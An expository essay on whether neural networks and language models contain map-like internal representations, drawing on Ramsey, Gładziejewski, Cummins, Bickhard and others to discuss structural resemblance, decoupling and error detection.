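# Whether neural networks have map-like internal representations that support error detection

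## Maps, detectors and the internal states of a neural network

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Psychologists and neuroscientists posit such states to explain how people and animals recognise things, remember them and find their way, and researchers use the same term for states they find inside artificial neural networks. A map is probably the most familiar representation. A town map mirrors the layout of the town. A traveller can use it to find her way, study it at home before she sets out, and discover that it is wrong if the streets don't match it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any states inside a neural network work like this or whether they only vary with things in the world.

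Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a hard case. Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that many of them have no direct contact with anything beyond language, because their inputs, outputs and training data are all text. If such a model contains a map of a city, it must have learned the map from descriptions.

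### Weights, activations and the next token

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with connections running from one layer to the next. Each connection has a number, its weight. A unit multiplies every number that reaches it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function g to the sum:

activation = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The result goes to the next layer. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer.

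During training, an algorithm runs the network on an example, measures how far off the output is, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Engineers usually leave the weights unchanged after training, but the network produces new activations for each input. The weights determine which pattern of activation a given input produces, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with a simple network.

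Most language models are transformers, a design that Millière and Buckner (2026) describe step by step in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector that is at first the same in every context. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vectors by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportion to their relevance. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it". Finally, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", "be" might get the highest probability. To produce a longer text, the program appends a probable token and repeats the computation.

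Training to predict tokens shaped the network, but that goal is not a complete description of what the network does. A map of the town might be what makes its predictions about the town accurate. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a system only predicts tokens and therefore cannot contain a map of anything. Researchers have to look inside the trained network to find out whether it contains one.

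### Reading a state out and changing it

Researchers most commonly examine a network's internal states with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read some property from the network's activations. To probe for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, for example, they run the model on many sentences for which they know the answer, record the activations at some layer, train the classifier on part of these records and test it on the rest. If the classifier does well on sentences that weren't in its training data, the activations contain the information. As Millière and Buckner stress, this finding is correlational, and it doesn't establish whether the model uses the information.

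Interventions go further, because the experimenter changes the activations or weights directly and observes what happens to the output. For example, a model that has read "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner report that when Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so something in the model had depended on that information. Researchers now routinely use this method to study grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses it to compare how models handle different types of sentence in which a phrase is separated from the place where it belongs.

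However, a system's output can depend on one of its parts without the system containing a map. If someone cuts the wire from a smoke alarm's sensor, the horn stops working, which shows that the horn depended on the sensor but not that the alarm contains a map.

### Smoke alarms and street maps

A smoke alarm is a detector: one of its states reliably occurs when a certain condition holds. Put one in the kitchen and one in the hall, and each does its job whatever the other is doing. On a street map, by contrast, a single dot is almost useless. The dots help a traveller because the distances and directions among them match the distances and directions among the places. William Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, traces the contrast to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who separated "icons", such as maps and pictures, which connect to their objects through likeness of structure, from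 "indices", such as the rings of a tree, which connect to the tree's age through cause or law. (Some philosophers deny that the two differ in kind once either of them is at work inside a mechanism.)

The standard definition of a likeness of structure comes from O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, adopts it as one of four conditions for a mechanism that represents. Take a set V of objects inside the system, with a set of relations among them, and a set O of things outside, with relations of their own. The two correspond in structure if, for at least some of the objects in V and some of their relations, there is

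- a one-to-one mapping f from objects in V to things in O, and
- a one-to-one mapping from relations on V to relations on O,

such that whenever a relation R holds between objects v₁ and v₂, the matching relation R′ holds between the things f(v₁) and f(v₂).

An invented example shows how this works. A town has a market, a station and a harbour along one straight road, in that order, and a library off to the side. A language model reads a sentence about each place, and one small layer of three units yields these activation vectors:

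- station: (3, 4, 1)
- market: (4.5, 6, 1)
- harbour: (0.3, 0.4, 1)
- library: (3, 4, 7)

None of this looks like a town. But work out the straight-line distance between each pair of vectors and set it beside the distance between the places:

| Pair | In the town | Between the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Station and market | 500 m | 2.5 |
| Station and harbour | 900 m | 4.5 |
| Station and library | 1,200 m | 6.0 |
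| Market and library | 1,300 m | 6.5 |
| Market and harbour | 1,400 m | 7.0 |
| Harbour and library | 1,500 m | 7.5 |

Suppose f maps each vector to its place, and the relation "less than 5 units apart" corresponds to "less than a kilometre apart". Two pairs of vectors are less than 5 units apart, and the corresponding two pairs of places are less than a kilometre apart. This correspondence is closer than the definition requires, since every distance converts at 200 metres per unit. The correspondence in a real network would be less exact. The words "at least some" in the definition allow for that, just as a street map can leave out the footpaths and still be a map.

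### Why correspondences are cheap

If we swap the labels on the market's and station's vectors, the distances no longer match. The station and the harbour are 900 metres apart, but their vectors are now 7.0 units apart, while the market and the harbour are 1,400 metres apart and their vectors only 4.5. We can still restore the correspondence by defining a new relation, R*, as a list of the pairs of vectors it holds for: the pair now labelled station and market, and the pair now labelled station and harbour. Under the new labels, R* holds between two vectors exactly when their places are less than a kilometre apart, which fully meets the definition's requirements.

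Four vectors can be paired with four places in 24 ways, and each pairing preserves structure if the relations among the vectors are chosen to suit it. The same is true of four coins in a pocket. If the mapping and the relations can be chosen freely, any collection of things corresponds to any other of the same size. Egan writes in *How to think about mental content*, "Mappings are cheap". The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes the same point in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, arguing that structural similarity is too liberal a basis for representation unless something restricts which relations among the internal states count.

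Restricting which relations count makes a match harder to get by luck. Suppose the relation must be ordinary distance between vectors, and the six distances among four vectors only have to be in the same order, from shortest to longest, as those among the four places. Six distances can fall into 720 orders. If the experimenter can still pair vectors with places as she likes, 24 of those orders give a match, so if all orders were equally likely she would succeed by luck one time in thirty. If the experiment also fixes the pairing, so that the station's vector is whatever the model computes on reading about the station, the chance drops to one in 720. With forty places instead of four, luck is no longer a serious explanation for a match.

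Probes bring back some of the freedom to fit any layout to a network's internal states. A real layer may have thousands of units, which lets a linear probe send almost any four vectors to any four points on a plane. Recovering the layout of the places a probe was trained on is therefore very weak evidence of a map. The probe must also correctly locate places it was not trained on.

Even if a correspondence passes such tests, the system may not use it. Shea notes that in many cases the structures clearly match but the system does not rely on the match when it uses its states. R* is an extreme case, since nothing in the network responds to R* as such. For this reason, most philosophers who favour structural accounts count only correspondences that the system exploits. Artiga (2026) lists ten versions of this view and quotes a description of it as "an emerging consensus", though he doubts that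 the notion can serve its purpose.

### The job description challenge

Ramsey gives the general principle behind that restriction, which he calls the job description challenge. A theorist who calls an internal state a representation must show how it serves inside the mechanism as a stand-in for something else, in a way that people would recognise from ordinary representations such as maps. Biologists who posited genes began by saying what a gene does, so they could then search for the chemical structure that does it. On Ramsey's account, cognitive scientists often skip this step. They find an internal state that responds to some input and call it a representation of that input, but never say what it does as a representation.

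A structure is a map only if something uses it as one. Driftwood on an empty beach may happen to lie in the pattern of a route to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until a walker steers by it. There is no walker inside a brain or a neural network, so the theorist has to find some other part of the mechanism that uses the state, and has to describe that use without assuming that the part has a mind of its own.

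Causal influence alone is not enough to make something a representation. Ramsey discusses the computer scientist Allen Newell's definition, which says that X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. But when digestion takes a beer as input, what happens next depends on what the drinker has already eaten, and the beer does not designate that food. Ramsey thinks detectors are not much better candidates. As Gładziejewski summarises the argument, a state that reliably occurs under some condition and then triggers a response is a dependable link in a causal chain, but that does not make it a representation.

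If scientists use the word "representation" however they please, it can stop explaining anything. Ramsey imagines a "representational" theory of disease in which the representations turn out to be viruses and bacteria, doing what viruses and bacteria always do. The theory might be good, but calling them representations would add nothing to it. Normally the word does add something, above all the possibility of explaining a failure by saying that the system had the world wrong. Tonneau, reviewing Ramsey's book, says that a definition has to be weak enough for representations to exist, but not so weak that they are everywhere, even in a stomach that "computes" because mathematics can describe its changes of state.

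Ramsey admits that his test ends in a judgement call, because he thinks the ordinary concept of representation has no precise definition. This is a weakness, since two careful people could judge the same mechanism differently. Still, a successful probe is not enough to meet the test, and a successful intervention is enough only if it also shows how the network uses the state.

### A wrong map and a wrong place on the map

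A state that can represent can also misrepresent, and someone using a map can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a traveller knows she is at the station, but her map puts the library 400 metres away instead of 1,200. She walks 400 metres and finds a car park. This is a map error, a fault in the stored layout, and fixing it requires changing the map. Another traveller has an accurate map but thinks he is at the market when he is at the station. He sets off for the harbour expecting to walk 1,400 metres and reaches the water after 900. This is a position error, and he only needs to correct where he places himself on the map.

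Cummins's *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) gives the theory behind the second case. It separates the content of a representation, which is what it is true of, from its target, which is what the system is using it to represent on a given occasion. Cummins's example is a chess program that looks a few moves ahead. It should describe the position those moves lead to, but it describes a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects a sound move. The description is accurate for the stalemate. "Error lives in the gap between target and content", Cummins writes, and the same description could be correct in one use and mistaken in another. In the case of the two travellers, the woman's map doesn't match its target, the town, and the man's finger doesn't match its target, his own location.

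A neural network can keep lasting facts about a layout from one text to the next, such as the harbour being 900 metres from the station, only if they are stored in its weights. O'Brien and Opie (2006), in *How do connectionist networks compute?*, argue that connection weights can themselves represent, which makes the idea of a map in the weights at least defensible. The narrator's position in the current story changes from sentence to sentence, so it is more naturally stored in the activations. A first guess is therefore that map errors are in the weights and position errors are in the activations.

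Map errors can arise in a model's activations as well as in its weights. If a prompt describes an imaginary town, the model has to work out the layout as it reads, and it may get that layout wrong. Faulty weights can also cause position errors, for instance by making a model consistently confuse two stations with similar names. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of which kind of error caused it, and comparing several answers helps more. If the model puts the library too close to the station however the question describes the traveller's location, a map error is more likely. A mistake that disappears once the prompt restates where the traveller is standing suggests a position error instead.

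## Four conditions for being an internal map

Both of those travellers find out that something is wrong. Gładziejewski treats this as part of what makes a map a map. On his account of 2015, a part of a mechanism earns the name "representation" if it shares four features with ordinary maps:

- structural resemblance: its layout corresponds to the layout of something else, and the mechanism depends on that correspondence to work properly
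- action guidance: another part of the mechanism uses it to steer what the system does
- decouplability: it can do this without causal contact with the thing it represents
- error detection: the mechanism can register that the representation is wrong

He asks what a scientist would have to find for the word "representation" to explain anything. He isn't trying to show that brains contain representations. He assumes that scientists explain a capacity by working out what each part of a system does and how the parts together produce the capacity. Just as an explanation of blood circulation identifies a part that pumps, a representational explanation has to identify a part that represents. The four conditions are his answer to Ramsey's challenge to say what that part does.

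### Why failing a condition settles little

Gładziejewski offers the conditions as jointly sufficient, but not as a definition. Like Ramsey, he suspects that nobody can define representation, because people apply the concept by comparison with typical examples. Something that meets all four conditions is enough like a map to count as a representation. Something that meets only three may still be a representation of a less typical kind. The concept of a bird works similarly. Anything that has feathers, sings, flies and builds nests is a bird, but a penguin is also a bird even though it can't fly.

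For anyone who accepts the account, showing that a structure in a neural network meets all four conditions would therefore be enough to count it as a representation, while showing that it fails one would establish only that it differs from a map in that respect. Gładziejewski (2015) confirms this reading in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, where he says that likeness to a typical representation may be enough to meet Ramsey's challenge but isn't necessary.

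Gładziejewski's wording is not always so careful. When he introduces error detection, he writes that a mechanism needs the internal resources for it in order to be "genuinely representational". Read alone, that sentence implies that a network without those resources contains no representations. Miłkowski (2017), in *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, reports that a Polish book by Gładziejewski goes further and provisionally defends the claim that only mechanisms of a closely related kind represent. Miłkowski objects that the book reaches this conclusion by eliminating rivals from a list of Ramsey's, and that the list is incomplete. He thinks the argument shows that structural similarity is sufficient for representation, but not that it is necessary.

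Artiga notes that philosophers with liberal views accept even detectors as representations, and critics of representation reply that such views make the notion trivial. That dispute is still open, so concluding that a network fails Gładziejewski's test is much safer than concluding that it represents nothing. Naming the failed condition makes the safer conclusion more useful.

### A car with a groove in it

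Gładziejewski explains the conditions with a toy example from Ramsey, who took it from Cummins. A self-driving car has to get through an S-shaped track without hitting the walls. The car contains a groove with the same S shape, and a rudder sits in the groove. As the car moves forward, the rudder slides along the groove. Where the groove bends, the rudder turns, which turns the steering wheel and the front wheels. The car gets through although nothing in it senses the walls.

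An S painted on the bonnet would also resemble the track in structure, but the car's success depends on the shape of the groove. If a mechanic recuts the groove, or a builder moves the walls, the car crashes. Gładziejewski tests whether a resemblance matters by asking whether changing it would change the success. This dependence is also his answer to an old objection, that resemblance runs in both directions while representation does not. He replies that the groove's function depends on the resemblance and the track's does not.

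Resemblance and success can both come in degrees. In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue that if a system exploits the resemblance, increasing or reducing it should make the system more or less successful. They expect this to hold only up to a point, because a very detailed map is slow to use and a model that fits past data too closely predicts new cases badly. Their biological example is the rat, which can find food in a maze without reliable landmarks. Certain cells in its hippocampus, a region of the brain, tend to be active together in a pattern that matches the distances between places. On their view, the rat should become less successful at finding food as the match gets worse.

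The groove also guides action, which requires something that uses it, called a consumer in philosophy. In the car, this is the steering wheel. Gładziejewski counts it as a consumer because its function succeeds only if its movements suit the track, it has causal contact with the groove but not with the track, and it performs its function properly only when the groove matches the track. The steering wheel can meet these conditions without understanding anything.

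Gładziejewski argues in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too* that guidance without correspondence is not enough. Three people crossing an unfamiliar city might be guided in different ways. A local leads one of them by the arm, another follows a trail of little red balls, and the third has a map. Only the person with the map relies on a match between her guide and the city's layout. If they get lost, all three can notice it, but only she can conclude that her representation was wrong.

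### What the key lacks

A key also works because its shape matches something else. Tonneau (2011) points out in *Metaphor and Truth* that when someone tries a bunch of keys on a new front door, the fit of the right key explains why the door opens. Yet nobody thinks the key represents the lock. Tonneau compares the key to the car described above. The car has no sensors and cannot detect any track, so in his view its groove is no more a representation than the key is.

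Gładziejewski adds decouplability and error detection because of such cases. He distinguishes two strengths of decoupling:

- A representation is weakly decouplable if it can guide action while neither it nor its consumer has any causal connection with the thing represented.
- It is strongly decouplable if it can guide action while the whole system has no causal connection with that thing.

The key works inside the lock, so it is not even weakly decouplable. The groove is weakly decouplable, because neither it nor the steering wheel touches the track. (The road would affect a real steering wheel through the tyres, but the example ignores this.) The groove is not strongly decouplable, because it is useful only while the car is on the track.

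For strong decoupling, the car needs a miniature of itself. Before setting off, it makes small grooves with more or less random shapes, fits each one into the miniature car, and runs that car through a miniature track. It then makes the full-sized groove in the shape of the one that did best. All this can happen in a garage, so the internal models guide the car's choices about a track it isn't on. Gładziejewski mentions a real robot, described by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson in 2006, that works somewhat like this.

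Ordinary maps have both uses. In *Predictive coding and representationalism*, Gładziejewski compares a driver following a satellite navigation map through a strange city with someone in a European flat who has only a map of Tokyo to go on. The driver corrects her decisions by what she sees through the windscreen, but she still relies on the map for turnings that are out of sight. Gładziejewski's account requires only the driver's weaker kind of detachment, so a network would not have to do what the reader of the Tokyo map does.

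Weak decoupling alone is probably not enough to make something a representation. When a locksmith copies a key, a machine traces the old key and cuts a blank to the same shape. The old key guides the cutter without either touching the lock, which may be across town, and the copy will work only if the old key matched the lock. But it's far from obvious that the old key thereby represents the lock. Gładziejewski concedes that a structure can guide action from a distance without being a representation in any useful sense, so he requires all four features together. He claims only that the combination avoids the known counterexamples, and allows that someone may find a new one.

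The car with the plain groove doesn't meet all four conditions because nothing in it registers a crash, so Gładziejewski doesn't have to defend it against Tonneau. Tonneau would probably not accept the improved versions either. He thinks that to use one thing to represent another, you need some knowledge of the second that doesn't come through the first, and he rejects internal representations altogether. Still, a car with sensors has a source of information about the track besides its groove, which meets part of his complaint.

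Miłkowski raises a different difficulty, about sensors, by imagining that the car also has bumpers that can turn the wheels if the groove fails. The steering would then have direct contact with the track, so under the conditions in Gładziejewski's book the groove would no longer represent anything, even though it works exactly as before. Animals have many such backups, so the requirement is too strong. Miłkowski suggests allowing contact between the consumer and the object as long as it isn't necessary. This is a small change to the 2015 article, whose definitions of decoupling already concern what the representation can do without contact. The same change would help with neural networks, which could easily contain a map and also pick up cues that make the map unnecessary for some questions.

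### Two ways of detecting an error

A system can detect an error in its representation only if the representation can be wrong. To show how a groove can be wrong, Gładziejewski distinguishes the track the car is actually on from the track this groove would get the car through. He takes the groove to represent the second. If the car enters an S-shaped track with a groove of some other shape, the two tracks differ and the car crashes. Cummins draws a similar distinction between target and content.

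An engineer watching from a balcony could compare the car's representation with the world and see the mismatch. Neither the car nor an animal can make that comparison for itself. Gładziejewski adopts a solution from the psychologist Mark Bickhard, who argued that a system can detect an error in its representation when an action guided by that representation fails. A mechanism could do this in two ways.

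One way to detect an error is to register the failure itself. The car has touch sensors along its sides, which send a signal through a feedback channel to a counter whenever the car scrapes a wall. After a certain number of scrapes, the counter stops the car and restarts the internal simulation, which looks for a better groove.

The other is to predict a signal and compare it with the one that arrives. Now the car has infrared sensors that measure its distance from the walls, and the miniature car has sensors of the same type. During the simulation, the mechanism records the miniature's readings and labels them with the groove and track that produced them. On the real track, a comparator sets the recorded readings beside the incoming ones and stops the car if they differ by too much. In symbols, with p for the predicted reading, r for the received one and θ for the threshold, the car stops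 when

|p − r| > θ

Suppose the simulation predicts that the left wall will be 40, 35 and 30 centimetres away at three successive points, and the car stops if the sensor reading differs from the prediction by more than 10 centimetres. The sensor reads 40, 31 and 12. The differences are 0, 4 and 18, so the car stops at the third point, 12 centimetres from the wall. A counter of scrapes would have registered nothing by then, because the car has not touched the wall. But prediction needs more machinery, because the predicted signal has to vary with the state of the representation and has to be the signal that the car would receive if the representation were accurate.

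Gładziejewski says that a reliable indicator of error is enough, provided that the mechanism reacts to it, so neither the counter nor the comparator has to represent the error. If detecting an error required a further representation, with the content "this groove is wrong", he would be using representations to explain what representations are. The groove is therefore a representation partly because of a component that works like a smoke alarm, and Ramsey would not count that component as a representation.

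An alarm of this kind can be false, since, as Gładziejewski notes, a system may miscalculate the difference between the two signals even though it has represented the world correctly. Even a genuine alarm doesn't identify what the mechanism should repair. In the example, the car goes back to its simulation to pick another groove. But if the miniature track is the wrong shape, the simulation will presumably favour the same groove again, and the car will scrape the same walls. The car would have to change the miniature track as well, but it can't work that out from a count of scrapes.

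### Emulators and predictive coding

Gładziejewski accepts that an account this strict might fit only philosophers' invented examples, but he also names two theories of the brain that he thinks satisfy all four conditions. One is Rick Grush's emulation theory. As Gładziejewski describes it, the brain contains emulators, internal models of the body and the world that predict sensory input. An emulator resembles its object because its activity unfolds as the body's does, and without this resemblance it would be useless to the motor system. The motor system is the consumer and relies on the predictions for fast, precise movement. Emulators can also run without any movement, in imagery and planning, which makes them strongly decouplable.

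For error detection, Grush's theory uses a Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to combine a prediction with a measurement. In the simplest case it works like this:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the measurement is more reliable relative to the prediction. If the emulator predicts that an elbow is at 30 degrees, the sensory measurement is 34 degrees, and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 31 degrees. The quantity in brackets is the output of a comparator, so comparing predictions with measurements is part of the theory's arithmetic.

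The other theory is predictive coding. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals and tries to reduce the difference between the predicted signals and the real ones, which is the prediction error. It makes the predictions with a generative model, an internal model of how things in the world cause sensory signals. To settle on a cause for the current signal, the brain approximates a rule of probability:

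P(cause | signal) ∝ P(signal | cause) × P(cause)

In Gładziejewski's example, a striped shape could be a tiger or a plush toy. If both would look the same, the signal doesn't favor either, and the brain has to rely on how common each one is. If tigers are four times as common locally, the odds are four to one that the shape is a tiger. If the shape then makes a noise that is twenty times as probable from a tiger, the odds rise to eighty to one.

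On Gładziejewski's reading, the generative model resembles the world in how likely each cause is to produce each pattern of sensation, how causes affect one another over time, and how common each cause is. The model also guides action, because in the version of the theory he discusses, reducing prediction error serves to keep the organism out of dangerous states. For example, a brain that mistakes a tiger for a toy may endanger the organism by trying to hug it. The model's predictions come slightly before the sensory signals, so it is detached in the way a satellite navigation map is. Gładziejewski thinks imagery and dreams may show complete detachment too, but he calls this speculative.

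Error detection is the easiest condition for predictive coding to meet, since the theory centers on prediction error. When the error grows large enough, the brain looks for a better hypothesis. Gładziejewski observes that the theory allows two repairs. The brain can keep the model and change its guess about what is in front of it, which corrects a position error. It can also learn new parameters for the model, which is slower and corrects a map error.

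A brain that reduces its prediction error ends up with internal states that reliably track outside causes, as detectors do, so one might still suspect that the theory describes detectors. Gładziejewski answers that the tracking comes about differently. An outside condition sets off a detector, whereas a generative model produces its predictions from within and the incoming signal only corrects them.

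If the two theories are right, brains contain representations in a demanding sense, but the fact that a theory fits the four conditions is not evidence that it is true. Gładziejewski accepts this and adds that the neural details of predictive coding still need to be worked out.

### Actions, absence and feedback in an artificial network

The car drives and animals move, but a language model produces tokens, which may not count as action. Gładziejewski doesn't restrict action to movement, since he lets representations guide decisions and categorisation too. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski define success even more broadly, as how well a mechanism performs its function by any scientifically respectable measure. Giving correct directions could therefore count as success. But the 2015 article, following Bickhard, ultimately ties success to an organism keeping itself alive, and a language model has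 no obvious counterpart to that.

The choice of measure matters because, on this account, the conditions of success determine what the map represents. Suppose that most guidebooks put the library 400 metres from the station, when the real distance is 1,200. A model that learned from the guidebooks will predict their sentences best if its internal layout also puts the library at 400 metres. If success means predicting text, this layout is accurate and represents the town as the guidebooks describe it. The same layout would be a bad map of the real town if success meant getting travellers to the library.

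It is also unclear when the object counts as absent. A model trained only on text never has direct contact with the town, but that alone shouldn't be enough to pass the decoupling condition, because the town affected the people who wrote about it and their texts affected the model's weights. Miłkowski raises a similar problem about a person who imagines a hippopotamus seen the day before. A causal chain runs from the animal to the image, and Miłkowski complains that Gładziejewski never says where "direct interaction" ends. If the town exists only in a prompt, the description is the model's only contact with it, and attention can return to that description at every step. The experimenter might therefore apply the condition more strictly and require the map to work when the relevant part of the description is no longer available.

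Training corrects a network's wrong predictions, but the training program makes the comparison that feedback requires, and the network itself may have no part that does. Whether the program belongs to the mechanism depends on where the mechanism's boundary lies. Miłkowski notes that philosophers who favour this style of explanation disagree about how to draw that boundary.

Even with a generous boundary, training errors wouldn't be enough to show that a network has an internal map. In *Action Guidance is not Enough*, Gładziejewski imagines two robots whose neural networks contain no representations. Both receive a signal when their actions fail. One uses it to correct its movements immediately, and the other uses it to change its connection weights so that it will act differently in future. Each robot detects a practical failure, but he denies that this makes it represent anything, because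 no representation was guiding its actions to begin with. Training changes a language model in much the same way as the second robot, so researchers would need independent evidence that the model has a map before they could describe its training errors as errors in that map.

After training, a language model can get feedback only through its input. While the model writes, much of its new input is its own output, which is a poor check on its map. The user's next message, a tool result or the next line of a text it is reading could be a better check. Some artificial networks have a built-in comparator, a component that compares predicted input with received input. The standard transformer has none, so if a language model makes that comparison when it reads, it must have learned to.

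## Must a system be able to detect its own errors?

Gładziejewski asks for error detection because people who use maps can find out that the maps are wrong, but he allows that something could be a representation without it. Bickhard goes further in *Interaction and Representation*, holding that a state represents something for a system only if the system itself could detect that the state is wrong. He calls this "system detectable error". If he is right, a neural network that can't detect errors in its internal states has no representations of its own, however closely those states match the world. Ori Hacohen and Kenneth Aizawa reject the requirement in *Error detection is not necessary for representation* (2026), and some of the best-known theories of representation don't include it.

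### Wrong for an observer, wrong for the system

Bickhard begins with theories that explain representation by correspondence. In a simple version, a state represents cows because cows reliably cause it. Such theories have trouble explaining any error, detectable or not, as *Misinformation* (1989) notes about theories that grew up around Fred Dretske's work. Suppose a horse on a dark night causes the same state. We would like to call that a mistake, but the state now corresponds both to cows and to horses on dark nights, so perhaps it represents "cow or horse on a dark night" and is correct both times.

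Jerry Fodor answered that the two causes are not on a par. Horses set off the state only because cows do, whereas cows would set it off even if horses never did. So the state is about cows, and the horse is an error. Bickhard has doubts about this answer, but his main complaint would stand even if it sorted every error correctly. Only an observer who can already recognise cows, horses and the state itself could do the sorting, and the animal is not in that position. His argument runs roughly as follows:

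1. A state represents something for a system only if it can be true or false for that system, and not just for an observer.
2. A state can be false for a system only if the system could, at least potentially, detect that it is false.
3. If correspondence is what makes a state a representation, then to detect an error the system must compare what the state corresponds to now with what it is supposed to correspond to.
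4. No system can make that comparison, because it would need access to the world that does not go through the very states it is checking.
5. So if correspondence is what makes states representations, no state represents anything for the system that has it.

Dretske, in later work, and Ruth Millikan tried to explain error by giving representations a function. For example, a frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Some state in its brain helped its ancestors eat because it tended to occur when a fly was near, so on these theories the state has the function of indicating flies. If a pebble triggers the state, the state has failed at its function, and that failure is the misrepresentation. Bickhard asks how the frog could discover this error. It would have to compare the pebble with the history of its ancestors' dealings with flies, and a frog knows nothing about that history.

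Bickhard's other example is a cell. A signalling molecule docks on a receptor in the cell's surface and starts activity inside, which evolution has adapted to the conditions that release the molecule. A poison that mimics the molecule can start the same activity, but only because the genuine molecule can. This is the same asymmetric dependence that Fodor found between horses and cows. Yet Bickhard sees no reason to say that the cell mistook one thing for another, because describing what the parts do accounts for everything that happened.

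The poison molecule example is a good reason to doubt that Fodor's condition is enough for representation. It is much weaker support for the claim that error detection is the missing condition, because a receptor is only a detector, and a theorist who requires structural resemblance can exclude it without mentioning error detection.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 2, because "false for the system" can mean two things. It might mean that the system's own state is false and that this affects how the system fares. In that sense, the frog's error is an error for the frog, which loses a meal whether or not it notices. Or it might mean that the system can detect the falsity. Bickhard needs this second, stronger reading, and he argues for it by claiming that only what can be in error for the system can be "not in error" for it. That gives someone who starts with the weaker reading little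 reason to abandon it. Hacohen and Aizawa call the condition unmotivated, and their objection seems strongest here.

### What a frog could find out

Bickhard proposes an alternative to correspondence. At any moment an animal can do several things, and it needs some internal indication of which actions are available and how each would turn out. If these outcomes were states of the world, the animal would have to represent them, and the account would be circular. Bickhard therefore makes them internal states of the animal. The frog's visual processing sets up a pointer to tongue-flicking, and a further pointer from tongue-flicking to the internal state that normally follows it, such as the state of having eaten. If the frog flicks its tongue and does not enter that state, the indication was wrong. This failure can influence what the frog does next without being represented, because it is a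 fact about which state the frog is in.

An indication of this kind has truth conditions, because it is true only if the action would lead to the expected state in the current surroundings. These conditions are implicit, because nothing in the frog specifies what the surroundings must be like. Bickhard concludes that the frog represents chances to flick its tongue and eat, rather than flies.

This changes what counts as an error. Suppose a frog eats a fake fly made of nourishing jelly. If the frog's state has the function of indicating flies, the frog has misrepresented the jelly, but on Bickhard's theory it has made no error. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski recall that Fodor contrasted frogs with Macbeth, who starts at the mere appearance of a dagger but can recover from the mistake, while a frog cannot tell flies from pellets. Fodor and Bickhard need not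 disagree about what frogs can do. They assign the frog's state different contents, and whether an error is detectable depends on the content. A theorist can therefore always meet the detection requirement by choosing a modest enough content, which is a reason for caution about any quick verdict that a system meets it.

Bickhard also argues that a system can change its representations in response to their errors only if it can detect those errors. He thinks any "learning" without such detection was built in beforehand. This argument gives premise 2 some independent support, but less than he needs. It doesn't cover innate representations, and the frog's may well be innate. An error signal also doesn't have to concern a representation. Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that some controllers revise their models through plain negative feedback, without being sensitive to what the models are about.

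Bickhard thought the connectionist networks of his day failed his test because they only sorted input patterns into classes. Sorting is useful for setting up indications like the frog's, but it doesn't represent what the inputs come from. This description is reasonable for a classifier that gives one answer and stops, but it is less accurate for a system whose outputs bring in new inputs, such as a chatbot.

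### Checking one representation against another

In Bickhard's account, a system learns of its errors by acting. Krystyna Bielecka looks for another way in her Polish book *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019). She argues that Fodor, Dretske and Millikan all allow for error but do not explain how the system could detect it. She keeps the idea that representations have biological functions and adds a check for coherence. Because a system can't compare a representation directly with the world, it compares one representation with another. If the two conflict, at least one is wrong.

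Bielecka and Miłkowski explain the idea with the Watt governor, a device that regulates a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open it. So the governor responds to a discrepancy. But if the belt driving the spindle begins to slip, the arms turn too slowly, the valve opens and the engine races. Nothing in the governor responds to the error in its measure of speed. A more advanced controller could compare two independent speed indicators. It would then be sensitive to accuracy, which Bielecka and Miłkowski require before they call discrepancy detection semantic.

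Some invented numbers show what the second indicator buys. Say that each indicator is wrong on one occasion in a hundred, and that the faults are independent. Then

P(at least one is wrong) = 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02

P(both are wrong) = 0.01² = 0.0001

If only one indicator is wrong, the readings disagree and the controller can react. It can miss an error only when both are wrong together, which happens in about one in 200 cases where at least one is wrong. But if the same belt drives both indicators, they go wrong together whenever it slips, and the controller can't detect the error because the readings still agree. Even when the controller detects an error, it can't determine from the two readings alone which indicator is wrong.

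In their 2020 chapter *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, Bielecka and Miłkowski claim that this kind of check makes truth and falsity causally relevant. The comparison itself is a computation that doesn't use the notions of truth or meaning, so the account is not circular. If a state's falsity brings it into conflict with another state, and the conflict changes what the system does next, then the falsity has had an effect inside the system. Scientists who explain behaviour by what an animal represents would then be citing a real cause.

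Strictly speaking, a system detects its errors by detecting conflict, which does not always coincide with falsity. Bielecka and Miłkowski cite an experiment on zebra finches as a real case of error detection. In experiments of this kind, researchers play a distorted sound over one of the bird's syllables while it is singing and look in its brain for a response to the mismatch. The bird can register a conflict between the expected and the heard syllable, but if its brain treats the conflict as bad singing, that is a false alarm, because the bird did not make the mistake it heard.

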